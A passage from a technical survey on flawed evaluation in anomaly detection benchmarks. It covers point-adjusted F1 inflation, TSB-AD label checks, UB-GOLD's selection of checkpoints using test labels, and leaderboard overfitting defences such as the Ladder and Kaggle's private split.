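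- They planted an artificial anomaly that looks natural. One person walked with a strong right step and a weak left one, so they replaced a single right step with a left one. Nine out of ten volunteers found it by careful inspection.

The archive's labels are public and appear in the file names. For example, the pulse series is called UCR_Anomaly_BIDMC1_2500_5400_5600 because the first 2,500 points are for training and the anomaly lies between points 5,400 and 5,600. The labels were private at first, when the archive's 250 series were the task in the 2021 KDD Cup competition, and Wu and Keogh planned to publish them after the contest. *Timeseries Anomaly Detection*, an account by the second-placed entrant, describes the competition.

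*The Elephant in the Room*, by Liu and Paparrizos, criticises the rule of one anomaly per series. Most real series contain several anomalies, and the paper argues that labelling only the most prominent one leaves other suspicious stretches unmarked, which is also a labelling error. This criticism seems fair. Wu and Keogh's rule makes the score easy to understand, but it rules out testing whether a detector can recognise a series with no anomalies.

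### Point adjustment

Better data do not help much if the scoring is too generous. Time-series papers often report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It requires a threshold, and many researchers use the one that gives the best F1 on the test labels. Correia, Goos and colleagues (2024) object in *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* that this disregards real-world conditions, where nobody has those labels.

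Before computing F1, many papers also apply point adjustment, a rule that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. If a detector flags at least one point in an anomalous stretch, the rule counts every point in the stretch as found. The argument for it is that one alarm during a server failure is enough to make an engineer investigate, so the detector doesn't need to flag every second of the failure.

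But a detector can easily hit a long stretch by chance. Suppose it flags 3% of points at random. It misses any given point with probability 0.97 and every point in a 100-point stretch with probability 0.97^100, or about 0.05, so it hits the stretch about 95% of the time. In general, a detector that flags a share p of points at random hits a stretch of length L with probability 1 − (1 − p)^L.

We can work out what this does to F1. Take a series of 10,000 points with five anomalous stretches of 100 points each:

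- The detector flags about 15 of the 500 anomalous points and 285 of the 9,500 normal ones. Without point adjustment, precision is 0.05, recall is 0.03 and F1 is about 0.04.
- With point adjustment, the 15 hits turn into about 476, because the detector has probably touched nearly every stretch. Precision rises to 0.63, recall to 0.95 and F1 to about 0.76.

Longer stretches inflate the score more. If the 500 anomalous points form one stretch, a detector that flags only 1% of points at random will flag at least one point in the stretch more than 99% of the time and get an F1 of about 0.91. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) shows an example in which the rule raises a real detector's F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

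*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) measured the inflation by comparing seven published neural-network detectors with random numbers on five multivariate datasets: two from small-scale water plants, two from NASA spacecraft and one from servers. The table gives the F1 of the random numbers and the best point-adjusted F1 among the seven detectors.

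| Dataset | Random, no adjustment | Random, adjusted | Best detector, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| WADI (water distribution) | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| MSL (Mars rover) | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| SMAP (satellite) | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Random numbers beat all seven detectors on every dataset except SMD, though the margin on MSL was only 0.004. Anomalous stretches average 90 points in SMD and run to hundreds or thousands in the other datasets.

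Kim and colleagues then dropped point adjustment and compared the seven detectors with an untrained network and a crude detector that scores each window of data by the size of its values. Only GDN, a graph-based network, beat both on more than one dataset. This is the more worrying result because it suggests that the detectors were weak as well as overrated.

They proposed a stricter rule, PA%K, which credits the whole stretch only if the detector flags more than K% of it. *TimeSeriesBench* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2024) defends the idea that one alarm per failure is enough for an engineer, and changes the weights instead. One option is to count each stretch as a single event. In the example above, the random detector would then have about five hits and 285 false alarms, and its F1 would fall to about 0.03. The paper's own version gives a stretch of k points a weight of ln(k + e), so a 100-point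 stretch counts for 4.6 instead of 100, and a few long failures no longer outweigh the false alarms in the score.

*TimeSeriesBench* also has an online leaderboard, which Si and colleagues describe as the first for time-series anomaly detection. Its datasets and their labels are public.

### TSB-AD: checking 1,070 series

Liu and Paparrizos tried to repair the old collections rather than abandon them. Their suite, TSB-AD (2024), has 870 univariate and 200 multivariate series from 40 datasets. They started with 33 public datasets and turned informative channels of the multivariate series into extra univariate ones. Four people inspected the series and removed those with obvious flaws. Then the researchers ran many detectors on what was left in order to check the labels:

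1. If at least one detector finds the labelled anomalies at some threshold, with no misses and no false alarms, the labels pass.
2. If the best detector makes up to two misses and two false alarms, the researchers look at where the detectors raise their alarms. They extend a label if the alarms are right beside it. Otherwise they cut the series down to the parts with reliable labels.
3. If the detectors do worse than that, the researchers look for similar patterns elsewhere in the series. If an unlabelled stretch looks just like the "anomaly", they discard the series.
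4. If there is no such stretch, the anomaly may be hard to find, or the series may contain too little information to reveal it. To tell which, they plant an artificial anomaly and see whether the detectors respond.

The suite retains 259 of the 367 Yahoo series, 28 of Numenta's 58, 43 of NASA's 81, and 228 of the 250 in the UCR archive, which Wu and Keogh built to avoid flaws.

This is a serious attempt to fix wrong labels, but it probably makes the suite favour anomalies that current methods can already detect. An anomaly has to pass further checks only if no existing detector can find it. For the converted channels, Liu and Paparrizos even kept the series on which detectors scored highest. The old density problem also partly remains, with 18.6% of the data anomalous in one set of long heart recordings.

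Liu and Paparrizos deliberately kept trivial series because, they argue, sophisticated methods often fail even on those. Their results support this. On Yahoo, where a single line of code with the right settings solves most series, the best detector in the study scored 0.81, and the detector that ranked first overall scored only 0.14.

#### Tuning and evaluation

TSB-AD sets aside about 15% of each dataset for tuning. It then samples the series so that the largest datasets don't dominate, which leaves 48 univariate series for tuning and 350 for evaluation, and 20 multivariate series for tuning and 180 for evaluation. LOF, for example, has 15 candidate settings (five neighbour counts, each combined with three distance measures). Liu and Paparrizos pick the setting that does best on the tuning series and use it unchanged on the evaluation series.

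This gives researchers a legitimate place to tune, which most anomaly benchmarks lack. It is somewhat unrealistic, because a factory with a new machine has no labelled faults from similar series to tune on. It also relies on researchers not to tune on the evaluation labels, since according to *No Scale Left Behind* (2026), every downloaded file includes the true labels in its last column.

#### The preferred metric

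Liu and Paparrizos compared ten metrics and chose VUS-PR, a version of AUPRC for time series. VUS-PR puts a buffer around each anomalous stretch and gives partial credit for high scores inside it, so a detector that reacts a few points late loses little of its score. The results are averaged over buffers of different widths. In one artificial example, random scores got 0.73 under point-adjusted F1 and 0.09 under VUS-PR.

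Paparrizos also co-invented VUS-PR, so an outside test is useful. Lyu ran one on the UCR archive. For each series, he took the best score among six real detectors and checked whether unskilled detectors, such as random noise, could reach 90% of it. He then ran the unskilled detectors repeatedly and kept only their best result.

| Metric | One attempt | Best of 41 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| VUS-PR | 2% of series | 8% |
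| VUS-ROC (the AUROC version) | 4% | 60% |
| Affiliation-F1 (rewards alarms near the anomaly) | 11% | 98% |

The difference arises because each series has only one short anomaly. A lucky random run can therefore reach an AUROC far above 0.5, but its AUPRC stays close to the share of anomalies, which is usually well under 1%. VUS-PR thus resists lucky runs well here, though Lyu found that it too becomes vulnerable on Numenta's data after many attempts.

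#### Simple methods and complex ones

The top univariate detector was Sub-PCA. It cuts the series into short windows, finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation among them, and flags windows that do not fit a combination of those patterns. The table gives average scores on the evaluation series for Sub-PCA and five other detectors.

| Detector | Type | VUS-PR | Point-adjusted F1 |
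|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-PCA | statistical | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| KShapeAD | clustering | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| MOMENT, fine-tuned | large pretrained model | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| CNN | small neural network | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| TimesFM | large pretrained model | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| AnomalyTransformer | transformer network | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Under point-adjusted F1, 23 of the other 31 detectors beat Sub-PCA, so the choice of metric alone could make large neural networks look much better than simple methods. Neural networks did rank first in some cases. TimesFM did so on series with single-point anomalies, and a small neural network did so on the multivariate track, although it, plain PCA and two other networks all scored 0.31.

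The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Sub-PCA scored 0.93 on records from a computing cluster but 0.03 on simulated engine data, where KShapeAD scored 0.89. On the UCR series, KShapeAD scored 0.38, Sub-PCA 0.12 and the small neural network 0.05.

MOMENT's score may be inflated by contamination, because its large training collection included anomaly benchmarks. On a subset held out of its training, MOMENT without fine-tuning fell from 0.38 to 0.12. KShapeAD, which had no such advantage, fell only from 0.40 to 0.32, so the subset is harder, but not by enough to explain MOMENT's drop. Private labels would not prevent this kind of contamination, because MOMENT learns by filling in hidden parts of a series, which doesn't require labels.

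### Where results stand in 2026

Small models are still competitive. *PaAno* (Park and Kang, 2026) reports the best results on both TSB-AD tracks with a small neural network that turns short windows into vectors. The method scores each new window by its distance to the nearest vectors from normal training data, so it is similar to the nearest-neighbour detectors that do so well on *ADBench*. TSB-AD is not close to saturation. Wizwand, an automatic tally of published results that nobody seems to have verified, lists a best VUS-PR of 0.52 on the univariate track and 0.49 on the multivariate one.

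However, not all scores published under the name TSB-AD are comparable. *PaAno+* (2026) uses all 350 univariate and 180 multivariate evaluation series. *Tiny but Trusted* (2026) uses 64 series from eight of the 23 univariate datasets, including 30 from Yahoo and none from the UCR archive. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) uses the 350 univariate series but, for comparison with earlier work, also reports results on the original UCR archive, including the series that Liu and Paparrizos removed.

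## UB-GOLD: what happens when test labels choose the model

Chemists often represent a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Graph-level anomaly detection looks for whole graphs that are unusual, such as a toxic compound among harmless ones. *Unifying Unsupervised Graph-Level Anomaly Detection and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark suite for this task called UB-GOLD. It has 35 datasets of molecules, proteins and social networks, and the paper compares 18 detectors.

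In four of the datasets, the anomalies are molecules that are active in toxicity tests. Eleven are classification datasets in which one class supplies the anomalies, and ten take their anomalies from a different dataset. In the other ten, the anomalous molecules differ from the normal ones in size, chemical scaffold or the protein they target. The detectors train only on normal graphs.

### How test labels got into the training loop

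In an October 2026 audit, Lu and Yan traced the history of UB-GOLD's public code. On 6 May 2024 the developers added a validation set of normal graphs, and later that day they added a rule that kept the checkpoint with the highest validation AUROC. The rule could not work because AUROC cannot be computed without anomalies. The next day they replaced the validation set with the test set, and by 27 May all 12 neural-network detectors in the code used the same template.

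At regular intervals during training, the code scores the test graphs, computes AUROC from their labels and saves the network if the result is a new best. At the end, it reloads the best checkpoint and reports its score. For eight of the 12 detectors, it also stops training after 30 evaluations without improvement. The network still trains only on normal graphs.

Wang and colleagues state that they had no validation set and chose hyperparameters by test performance, trying up to 20 random settings per detector and dataset, and they call the results "upper bounds". They don't say how they chose checkpoints, and Lu and Yan found no explanation in any published version of the paper or in the public peer reviews. Lu and Yan make no claim about intent, and they can't be sure that the published numbers came from this version of the code.

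### The best of thirty scores

Suppose a network has stopped improving, and its next 30 checkpoints all have a true AUROC of 0.70, the value they would get on unlimited test data. On a real test set, each score also has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The final checkpoint will score 0.70 on average, but the best of the 30 will score more:

- Any one checkpoint stays below 0.74, two standard deviations above the truth, with probability 0.977.
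- If the errors are independent and normally distributed, all 30 stay below 0.74 with probability 0.977^30, or about 0.5. The best score is therefore as likely as not to exceed 0.74.
- On average, the largest of 30 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.04, so the expected best score is 0.70 + 2.04 × 0.02, or about 0.74.

Nothing about the detector has improved. The gain grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, from about 0.02 with five to 0.05 with 100.

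Real checkpoints usually give a smaller gain because their errors are not independent. Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same network, and all checkpoints are scored on the same test graphs. Easy anomalies in the test set raise every score, including the final checkpoint's, so only errors that differ between checkpoints produce a gain. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.9, the expected best score in the example falls from 0.74 to 0.713.

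However, the errors can be much larger than 0.02. The test set of ENZYMES, one of UB-GOLD's protein datasets, has 20 anomalies and 100 normal graphs. The formula we applied to Wine gives a standard error of about 0.07 for an AUROC of 0.70 on this test set. Even with a correlation of 0.9 between checkpoints' scores, the best of 30 checkpoints would score about 0.745 on average.

### What the audit measured

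Lu and Yan reran UB-GOLD's 12 neural-network detectors and nine newer ones on nine of the datasets. In each run they held out 20% of the normal training graphs, trained the network to the end and recorded its test AUROC along the way. They then applied three selection rules to the same run:

- Take the checkpoint with the highest test AUROC, as UB-GOLD's code does.
- Take the final checkpoint.
- Take the checkpoint that gives the held-out normal graphs the lowest average anomaly score. This requires no labelled anomalies.

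Since the rules choose among the same checkpoints, any difference in score comes from the choice. In separate runs, Lu and Yan replaced UB-GOLD's tuned hyperparameters with the defaults in the code. The table gives the average AUROC of four leading detectors and of two simple references, which have no checkpoints. "Combined statistics" uses a graph's size, counts of small patterns in it and its node labels.

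| Detector | Best on test | Final | Held-out normals | Held-out normals, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVTGAD | 0.761 | 0.710 | 0.711 | 0.665 |
| SIGNET | 0.747 | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.693 |
| GOOD-D | 0.723 | 0.677 | 0.676 | 0.668 |
| OCGTL | 0.721 | 0.687 | 0.688 | 0.601 |
| Combined statistics | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| Size only | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.573 |

For UB-GOLD's 12 detectors, choosing by test AUROC beat the final checkpoint by 5.12 points, where a point is 0.01 of AUROC. The 95% interval is 3.97 to 6.24 and accounts only for the choice of datasets. It widened to 3.63 to 6.90 when Lu and Yan also treated the detectors as a sample. Choosing by test AUROC beat the held-out rule by 4.13 points. Every detector gained at least 2 points on average in both comparisons.

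Tuning the hyperparameters raised scores by an average of only 1.53 points over the defaults (0.64 to 2.42), and nearly half of that average comes from a single detector, OCGTL, which gained 8.76. So the tuning, which the paper discloses, inflated the scores much less than the practice it leaves out. The tuning's true effect may be somewhat larger, because the defaults may themselves have been tuned on these datasets earlier.

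In five further tests with anomalies from a different dataset, the gain over the final checkpoint was 9.84 points, but the tuned hyperparameters had no clear benefit.

### Luck and better checkpoints

A checkpoint chosen with test labels may have been lucky, or it may really be better than the final one. To separate the two, Lu and Yan split the test graphs into halves, chose a checkpoint on one half and scored it on the other. It beat the final checkpoint by 2.86 points. Choosing directly on the half used for scoring added another 3.64. About half of the total gain of 6.50 points therefore depends on selecting and reporting on the same graphs. (The total is larger than before because half a test set gives noisier scores.)

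Lu and Yan also shuffled the test labels, which removed any relation between the labels and the graphs. The best checkpoint still beat the final one by 3.80 points. This is an upper limit on the gain from chance under UB-GOLD's rule, because they searched the whole of training without stopping early.

The detectors differ a lot in this respect. One that combines a graph network called InfoGraph with Isolation Forest kept 8.44 points on the other half of the graphs, so its earlier checkpoints were better, while SIGNET kept nothing. The oddest case is GLADPro, one of the newer detectors. On a dataset of molecules called AIDS, its own code reports the checkpoint from the first pass over the data, with an AUROC of 0.55, because the score had fallen to 0.34 by the end. Following the published procedure would thus mean reporting the score of an almost untrained network.

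A chemist with no labelled anomalies gets neither part of the gain, because the part due to luck does not carry over to new molecules and finding the better checkpoints requires labels.

### What happened to the ranking

SIGNET and CVTGAD stayed in the top two under all three checkpoint rules, as long as they kept their tuned hyperparameters, but the ranking below them changed. Of the 66 possible pairs among the 12 detectors, eight swap order between the test-label rule and the held-out rule, and 18 do if the hyperparameters also go back to their defaults. Changing only the random seed swaps two to five pairs. With only nine datasets, the differences between individual detectors are also too uncertain to rank them precisely. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Lu and Yan found no significant difference between any two of the 12 under any rule.

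Every detector in UB-GOLD had much the same advantage, so the comparison between them is less distorted than the scores themselves. The greater danger is in later papers that copy those scores. The paper on GLASS, a newer detector, reports 90 baseline results that UB-GOLD also reports, and the values are identical in 89 cases. A new method that reported its final checkpoint would be at a disadvantage of several points against such baselines. The copied scores may also be for a different task, because UB-GOLD's code treats the larger class as anomalous on five datasets, whereas GLASS always uses the smallest class.

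A selection rule can also change which detector ranks first. *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that look for anomalous nodes within one large graph, such as fraudulent accounts in a payment network. These detectors get a few labelled anomalies of one kind, which allows a legitimate validation set. Selecting by the best validation score instead of the best test score changed the leader on two of seven graphs.

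Using test labels to choose the model raised the score of Hossain and colleagues' own detector by 4.5 to 8.0 points on three small graphs with relabelled classes, but by only 0.2 to 1.4 points on three graphs with real fraud. They attribute the difference to how the benchmarks were built. Another explanation is that the relabelled graphs contain several classes of anomaly, and the validation set covers only one of them. The fraud graphs have only one class of anomaly, so their validation scores predict test scores better.

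### An older habit

Lu and Yan inspected the code of 14 other graph-level projects and found that eight also used test labels to choose checkpoints or hyperparameters. Five did not, and for the remaining one they could not tell which results the paper reports. Some developers disclose the practice. In the instructions for their code, CVTGAD's developers explain why it reports the best test epoch.

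In *Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Deep Outlier Detection*, Ding, Zhao and Akoglu (2022) trained more than 35,000 models to see how much five neural-network detectors depend on their settings. On images of handwritten digits, with 4 as the normal class, the GANomaly detector's AUROC ranged from 0.17 to 0.96. The published scores they checked were consistently above the average over all settings. On a related digit task, for example, GANomaly's published score was 0.795 and its average was 0.668.

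A published score above the average doesn't prove that anyone used the test labels, because a developer should be able to pick better settings than a random draw. But most of the surveyed papers gave a "recommended" setting without saying where it came from, and some openly chose important settings using test data. Four years later, neural networks are still sensitive to their settings. In *MacrOData*, Ding and colleagues tried only five random settings per method and attributed the neural networks' poor results mainly to this sensitivity.

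Test labels can also guide the choice of data augmentation, even though it doesn't look like a hyperparameter. Some image detectors train on normal pictures and altered copies of them, which stand in for the unknown anomalies. The copies might be rotated, flipped or missing a patch. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, tested three such detectors on 420 tasks and found that success depends on how closely the alteration resembles the real anomalies. In one example where the anomalies were flipped images, a detector had an AUROC of 0.98 when trained on flipped copies and 0.67 when trained on copies with missing patches. A poor match could even be worse than no altered copies.

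A researcher who knows that the test anomalies are scratches can choose an alteration that looks like a scratch, and the detector will seem to work without prior knowledge of the anomalies. Yoo and colleagues point out that several papers used different alterations for different datasets. This is fine if the user also knows what the anomalies will look like, as factory staff often do, but it is misleading when the paper claims to detect unknown kinds of anomalies.

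### Choosing without labels

The alternative to using test labels is to choose a checkpoint without labelled anomalies, but the available rules are weak. Lu and Yan tried several on the same training runs, including picking the checkpoint with the lowest training loss and the one halfway through training. Averaged over UB-GOLD's 12 detectors, the final checkpoint was only 0.1 points better than one picked at random. The best rule that they could apply to all 12 used held-out normal graphs, and it beat a random pick by 1.1 points. In an earlier pilot on four detectors, six other methods, including some that used artificial anomalies, did no better.

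The held-out rule sometimes fails badly. On MUTAG, a small set of molecules, SEGO, another of the newer detectors, had an AUROC of 0.77 at its final checkpoint but only 0.15 at the checkpoint the rule selected. One likely cause is that the scale of the anomaly scores can change during training. The average score on normal graphs may be low because the network recognises them well, or only because all its scores have shrunk, including those of anomalies.

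Training loss is also an unreliable guide to hyperparameters. Ding, Zhao and Akoglu found that the setting with the lowest loss often did much worse than a random one. They got better results by averaging the anomaly scores from all settings instead of choosing one. For the detector DeepSVDD, with some anomalies left in the training data, individual settings had an average AUROC of 0.82, and the combined scores had 0.93. The drawback is having to train a network for every setting, although Ding, Zhao and Akoglu also propose a version that shares parameters and takes 2–10% of the time.

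Other methods try to predict which setting will work:

- Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Hyperparameter Optimization for Unsupervised Outlier Detection*, learn from how settings performed on older, labelled datasets. They report average improvements of 58% over the default settings of LOF and 66% over those of Isolation Forest. The new dataset has to resemble some of the old ones for this to help.
- Yoo et al., in *DSV*, estimate without labels how well an alteration matches the anomalies in the test data. Their estimate chose better detectors than a range of alternatives on 21 tasks.
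- Li, Wang and van Leeuwen (2025), in *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, evaluate settings for graph detectors from the detector's own output. They call the use of test labels for this purpose "label leakage" and say that it leads to severe overestimates.

These results are encouraging, and the half-split experiment shows that better checkpoints often exist. But no selection rule has yet proved reliable across detectors and kinds of data. Scores will therefore be lower on a benchmark that bans the use of test labels for selection, but closer to what users can expect.

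### High scores without seeing structure

Even an honestly selected score does not show what a detector has recognised. On AIDS, a reference that uses only the size and density of each graph has an AUROC of 0.987. Lu and Yan therefore paired normal and anomalous test graphs of similar size on six datasets and recomputed the scores of eight detectors. The detectors' average AUROC fell from 0.611 to 0.538, not far above chance.

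To test this directly, they made anomalies that differ in structure but not in size. In real molecules, for example, they shrank a six-atom ring to four atoms and attached the other two as a chain. This kept the number of atoms, the number of bonds and the types of atom the same. They made three such changes to molecules and three to artificial graphs. A simple method that counts patterns of three to five connected nodes detected all six kinds of anomaly, with AUROCs from 0.86 to 1.00.

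Most of the neural networks did not detect the changes. Lu and Yan tested eight of UB-GOLD's detectors on the six changes, and the AUROC was 0.60 or lower in 39 of the 48 combinations. On the molecules, the detectors missed 18 of 24 combinations, but they missed only three when the same edits also made the molecules larger.

CVTGAD and GOOD-D were exceptions and found all three changes to the molecules. Both receive extra features, computed from random walks on the graph, that are sensitive to short rings. When Lu and Yan replaced these features with a constant, the two detectors missed every change that preserved size. Two newer detectors, SEGO and GLASS, found all six changes. The tests cover only a few artificial changes, so we can't use them to estimate how often any of these detectors would miss a real toxic molecule.

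### What private labels would have changed

If UB-GOLD's test labels had been kept private on a server that limited submissions, its training loop could not have computed a test AUROC at every evaluation, and the developers would have needed another rule for choosing the model. Lu and Yan mention that MVTec AD 2, an image benchmark, keeps its labels on an evaluation server.

As with the time-series collections, however, private labels would not have fixed the flaws in the data and would have made some errors harder to find. Lu and Yan found that, for two of the toxicity datasets, UB-GOLD's code trains detectors on the active molecules and then counts active molecules as anomalies in the test. For some detectors, the code also shuffles the test graphs after computing the scores but before collecting the labels, so a graph's score is paired with another graph's label.

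## Kaggle and ImageNet: what repeated use does to a hidden test set

A server that keeps test labels private still returns scores that depend on them. If a team changes one prediction and its accuracy goes up, the team has learned that example's label. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht write in their textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), that test data should ideally stay in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Once researchers use earlier test scores to design models, those models depend on the test data, and the usual statistical guarantees no longer hold.

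Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, and the annual challenge for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, both returned scores on hidden test sets for years. The resulting overfitting seems to have been small, though in theory it could have been severe. The reasons for this only partly apply to anomaly detection.

### When each choice depends on earlier scores

Suppose a team tests k classifiers on n hidden examples, and the score is accuracy, the share of correct answers. If the team builds all k classifiers before it sees any scores, the test set remains reliable. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound on the probability that at least one of the k test accuracies is off by more than ε:

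2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives √(ln(40k) / 2n). With 4,000 test examples, the error is at most 0.021 for one classifier, 0.032 for 100 and 0.036 for 1,000. This bound grows like √(log k / n), so testing ten times as many classifiers raises it only slightly.

This calculation fails if the team looks at each score before building the next classifier. We then have to count every classifier the team might have built, including those it never built. Suppose the team learned from each score only whether its latest attempt was an improvement. After k such answers there are 2^k possible histories, and each could lead to a different classifier. The logarithm of 2^k is proportional to k, so the error can grow like √(k/n). For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 examples, √(k/n) is 0.5. This leaves out a constant factor, but on a yes-or-no problem 0.5 is the difference in accuracy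 between random guessing and a perfect score.

### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

Blum and Hardt describe a simple attack that achieves this growth without any knowledge of the data:

1. Submit k lists of random yes-or-no answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%, which will be about half of them.
3. For each example, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, agreeing with about 50.6% of them on average when there are 4,000. A majority vote combines these small advantages, so it can be more accurate than any single list. The vote gets a given label right with probability of about Φ(0.564 × √(k/n)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares the vote with the best single list, which involves no adaptive step.

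| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81.4% |

All of these would score 50% on fresh data. Blum and Hardt's simulation had 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard. The combined answers' score rose steadily on those 4,000 and stayed at chance on the other 8,000.

Rounding the scores is a weak defence. The attack still works if each score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is 0.016 here, so Kaggle's rounding to five decimal places is too fine to stop it. In anomaly detection, an attacker can submit random anomaly scores, keep the submissions with an AUROC above 0.5, and average them. Few researchers would do this deliberately, but a team that averages its best-scoring models is doing something similar.

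### The Ladder

To limit overfitting, Blum and Hardt propose that leaderboards reveal less. Their Ladder algorithm reports a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. Suppose the margin is 0.01 and a team's best reported error rate is 0.20. If the team's next submission has an error rate of 0.195, the leaderboard still shows 0.20. If the following one has an error rate of 0.187, the leaderboard shows 0.19.

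This works because an error rate can't fall by 0.01 more than about 100 times, so nearly all of the answers are repeats, however many submissions the team makes. Recording the whole history only requires noting which submissions improved the score and what the new scores were. That takes roughly (1/η) × log(k/η) bits for a margin of η, compared with at least k bits if every submission gets a new score. A smaller margin gives more precise scores but reveals more about the test set, and the best compromise has an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

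The Ladder's guarantee is loose for small test sets. With 4,000 examples and the best choice of margin, the theorem limits the error to about 0.22 after 1,000 submissions and 0.24 after 10,000. On an ordinary leaderboard, the guessing attack inflates accuracy by 0.11 after 1,000 submissions and 0.31 after 10,000, so the Ladder's limit is lower than the attack's inflation only at the larger count. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) added randomness, which improved the rate at which the error bound shrinks with test set size n from 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4.

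Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen classifiers. The Ladder avoids this limit by tracking only the best result so far. The drawback is that a researcher whose submission falls short doesn't learn by how much.

In practice the Ladder does better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own margin from how much the new submission's errors differ from those of the previous best. Under an attack adapted to exploit it, the reported score stayed within the range expected from luck among k random lists. They also reran Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction competition with the Ladder, using 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. In the top ten, the only changes were that sixth and eighth place swapped in the final ranking and fifth to seventh place changed order on the public leaderboard. The competition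 had little overfitting to prevent, so the rerun shows only that the Ladder does no harm.

One weakness is that a team can register several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies the broader problem of checking many findings against the same reserved data, or holdout, and proposes two algorithms.

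Thresholdout compares an average on the training data, such as a model's accuracy, with the same average on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that; otherwise, the analyst gets a value with calibrated random noise added. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. Here it keeps the answers from depending too much on any single test example. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer is exponential in n, as long as the analyst overfits no more than about n² times.

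SparseValidate answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout and relies on most of the answers being unsurprising. Suppose an analyst asks 1,000 questions and at most ten of the answers are surprising. The surprises can then be placed in about 2^78 ways, compared with 2^1000 possible sequences if any answer could be yes or no. For accuracy measured on 4,000 examples, this reduces the error bound from the history-counting argument from 0.295 to about 0.085.

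### Which guarantees cover AUROC

Blum and Hardt assume that the score is an average of bounded losses over independent examples, and Thresholdout also needs averages of bounded quantities. Accuracy is such an average, but AUROC is not, because it averages over pairs of one anomaly and one inlier. The 10 anomalies and 119 inliers in Wine form 1,190 pairs, which are not independent. Misjudging one anomaly can lower the AUROC by 0.1, whereas one wrong answer among the 129 wines lowers accuracy by less than 0.01.

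The Ladder's counting argument would still work, since it doesn't depend on what the score measures, but the bound for a single fixed detector has to change. Hoeffding's inequality, the source of the exponential in the formula above, has a version for pairs in which the size of the smaller group replaces n. In anomaly detection, the smaller group is usually the anomalies. With ten anomalies, the bound for a single detector is 0.43, which is too loose to be useful, while with 1,000 it is 0.043.

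SparseValidate covers AUROC directly, because an analyst may ask any yes-or-no question about the holdout, including whether the AUROC is at least 0.8. But its protection also depends on how accurate the answer would be for a fixed detector, so it can't make up for a shortage of anomalies. Thresholdout has the further problem that a detector trained only on inliers has no training AUROC to compare with the holdout AUROC.

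A leaderboard could still apply the Ladder's rule to AUROC and report only improvements of at least, say, 0.01. This would reveal less than reporting exact scores, even if nobody could prove a useful limit on the error.

### Kaggle's public and private leaderboards

Kaggle guards against overfitting differently, by randomly dividing the test set into a public and a private part. It releases all the test examples without labels and without saying which part each belongs to. Participants submit predictions for every example. During the competition, the public leaderboard shows scores on the public part only. Afterwards, Kaggle reveals the scores on the private part, which decide who wins.

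This makes overfitting to the public part measurable, though it doesn't prevent it. Participants get no feedback from the private part until the end, so a model adapted to the public labels should do worse there. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Of these, 34 used accuracy, 40 used AUROC and the rest used other measures.

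They found little overfitting. In all but one of the competitions scored on accuracy, the public and private scores were nearly equal. The exception was a robotics competition in which the split wasn't properly random.

Roelofs and colleagues also looked separately at the top 10% of submissions, where one would expect the most overfitting. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, with 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public examples, this group's public scores were about one percentage point too high. With as many submissions, the guessing attack would have gained 14 points on a yes-or-no problem of that size. A speech-recognition competition had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public examples, yet its best entries did about a point better on the private part.

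Roelofs and colleagues did find irregularities with a stricter test, which calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as each submission's. In most of the four largest accuracy competitions, large gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top 10%. Teams' first submissions, made before any feedback, came closest to what chance would predict. Mild adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern. But the test doesn't account for the similarity among many submissions, and in a very large test set even a tiny gap is statistically significant.

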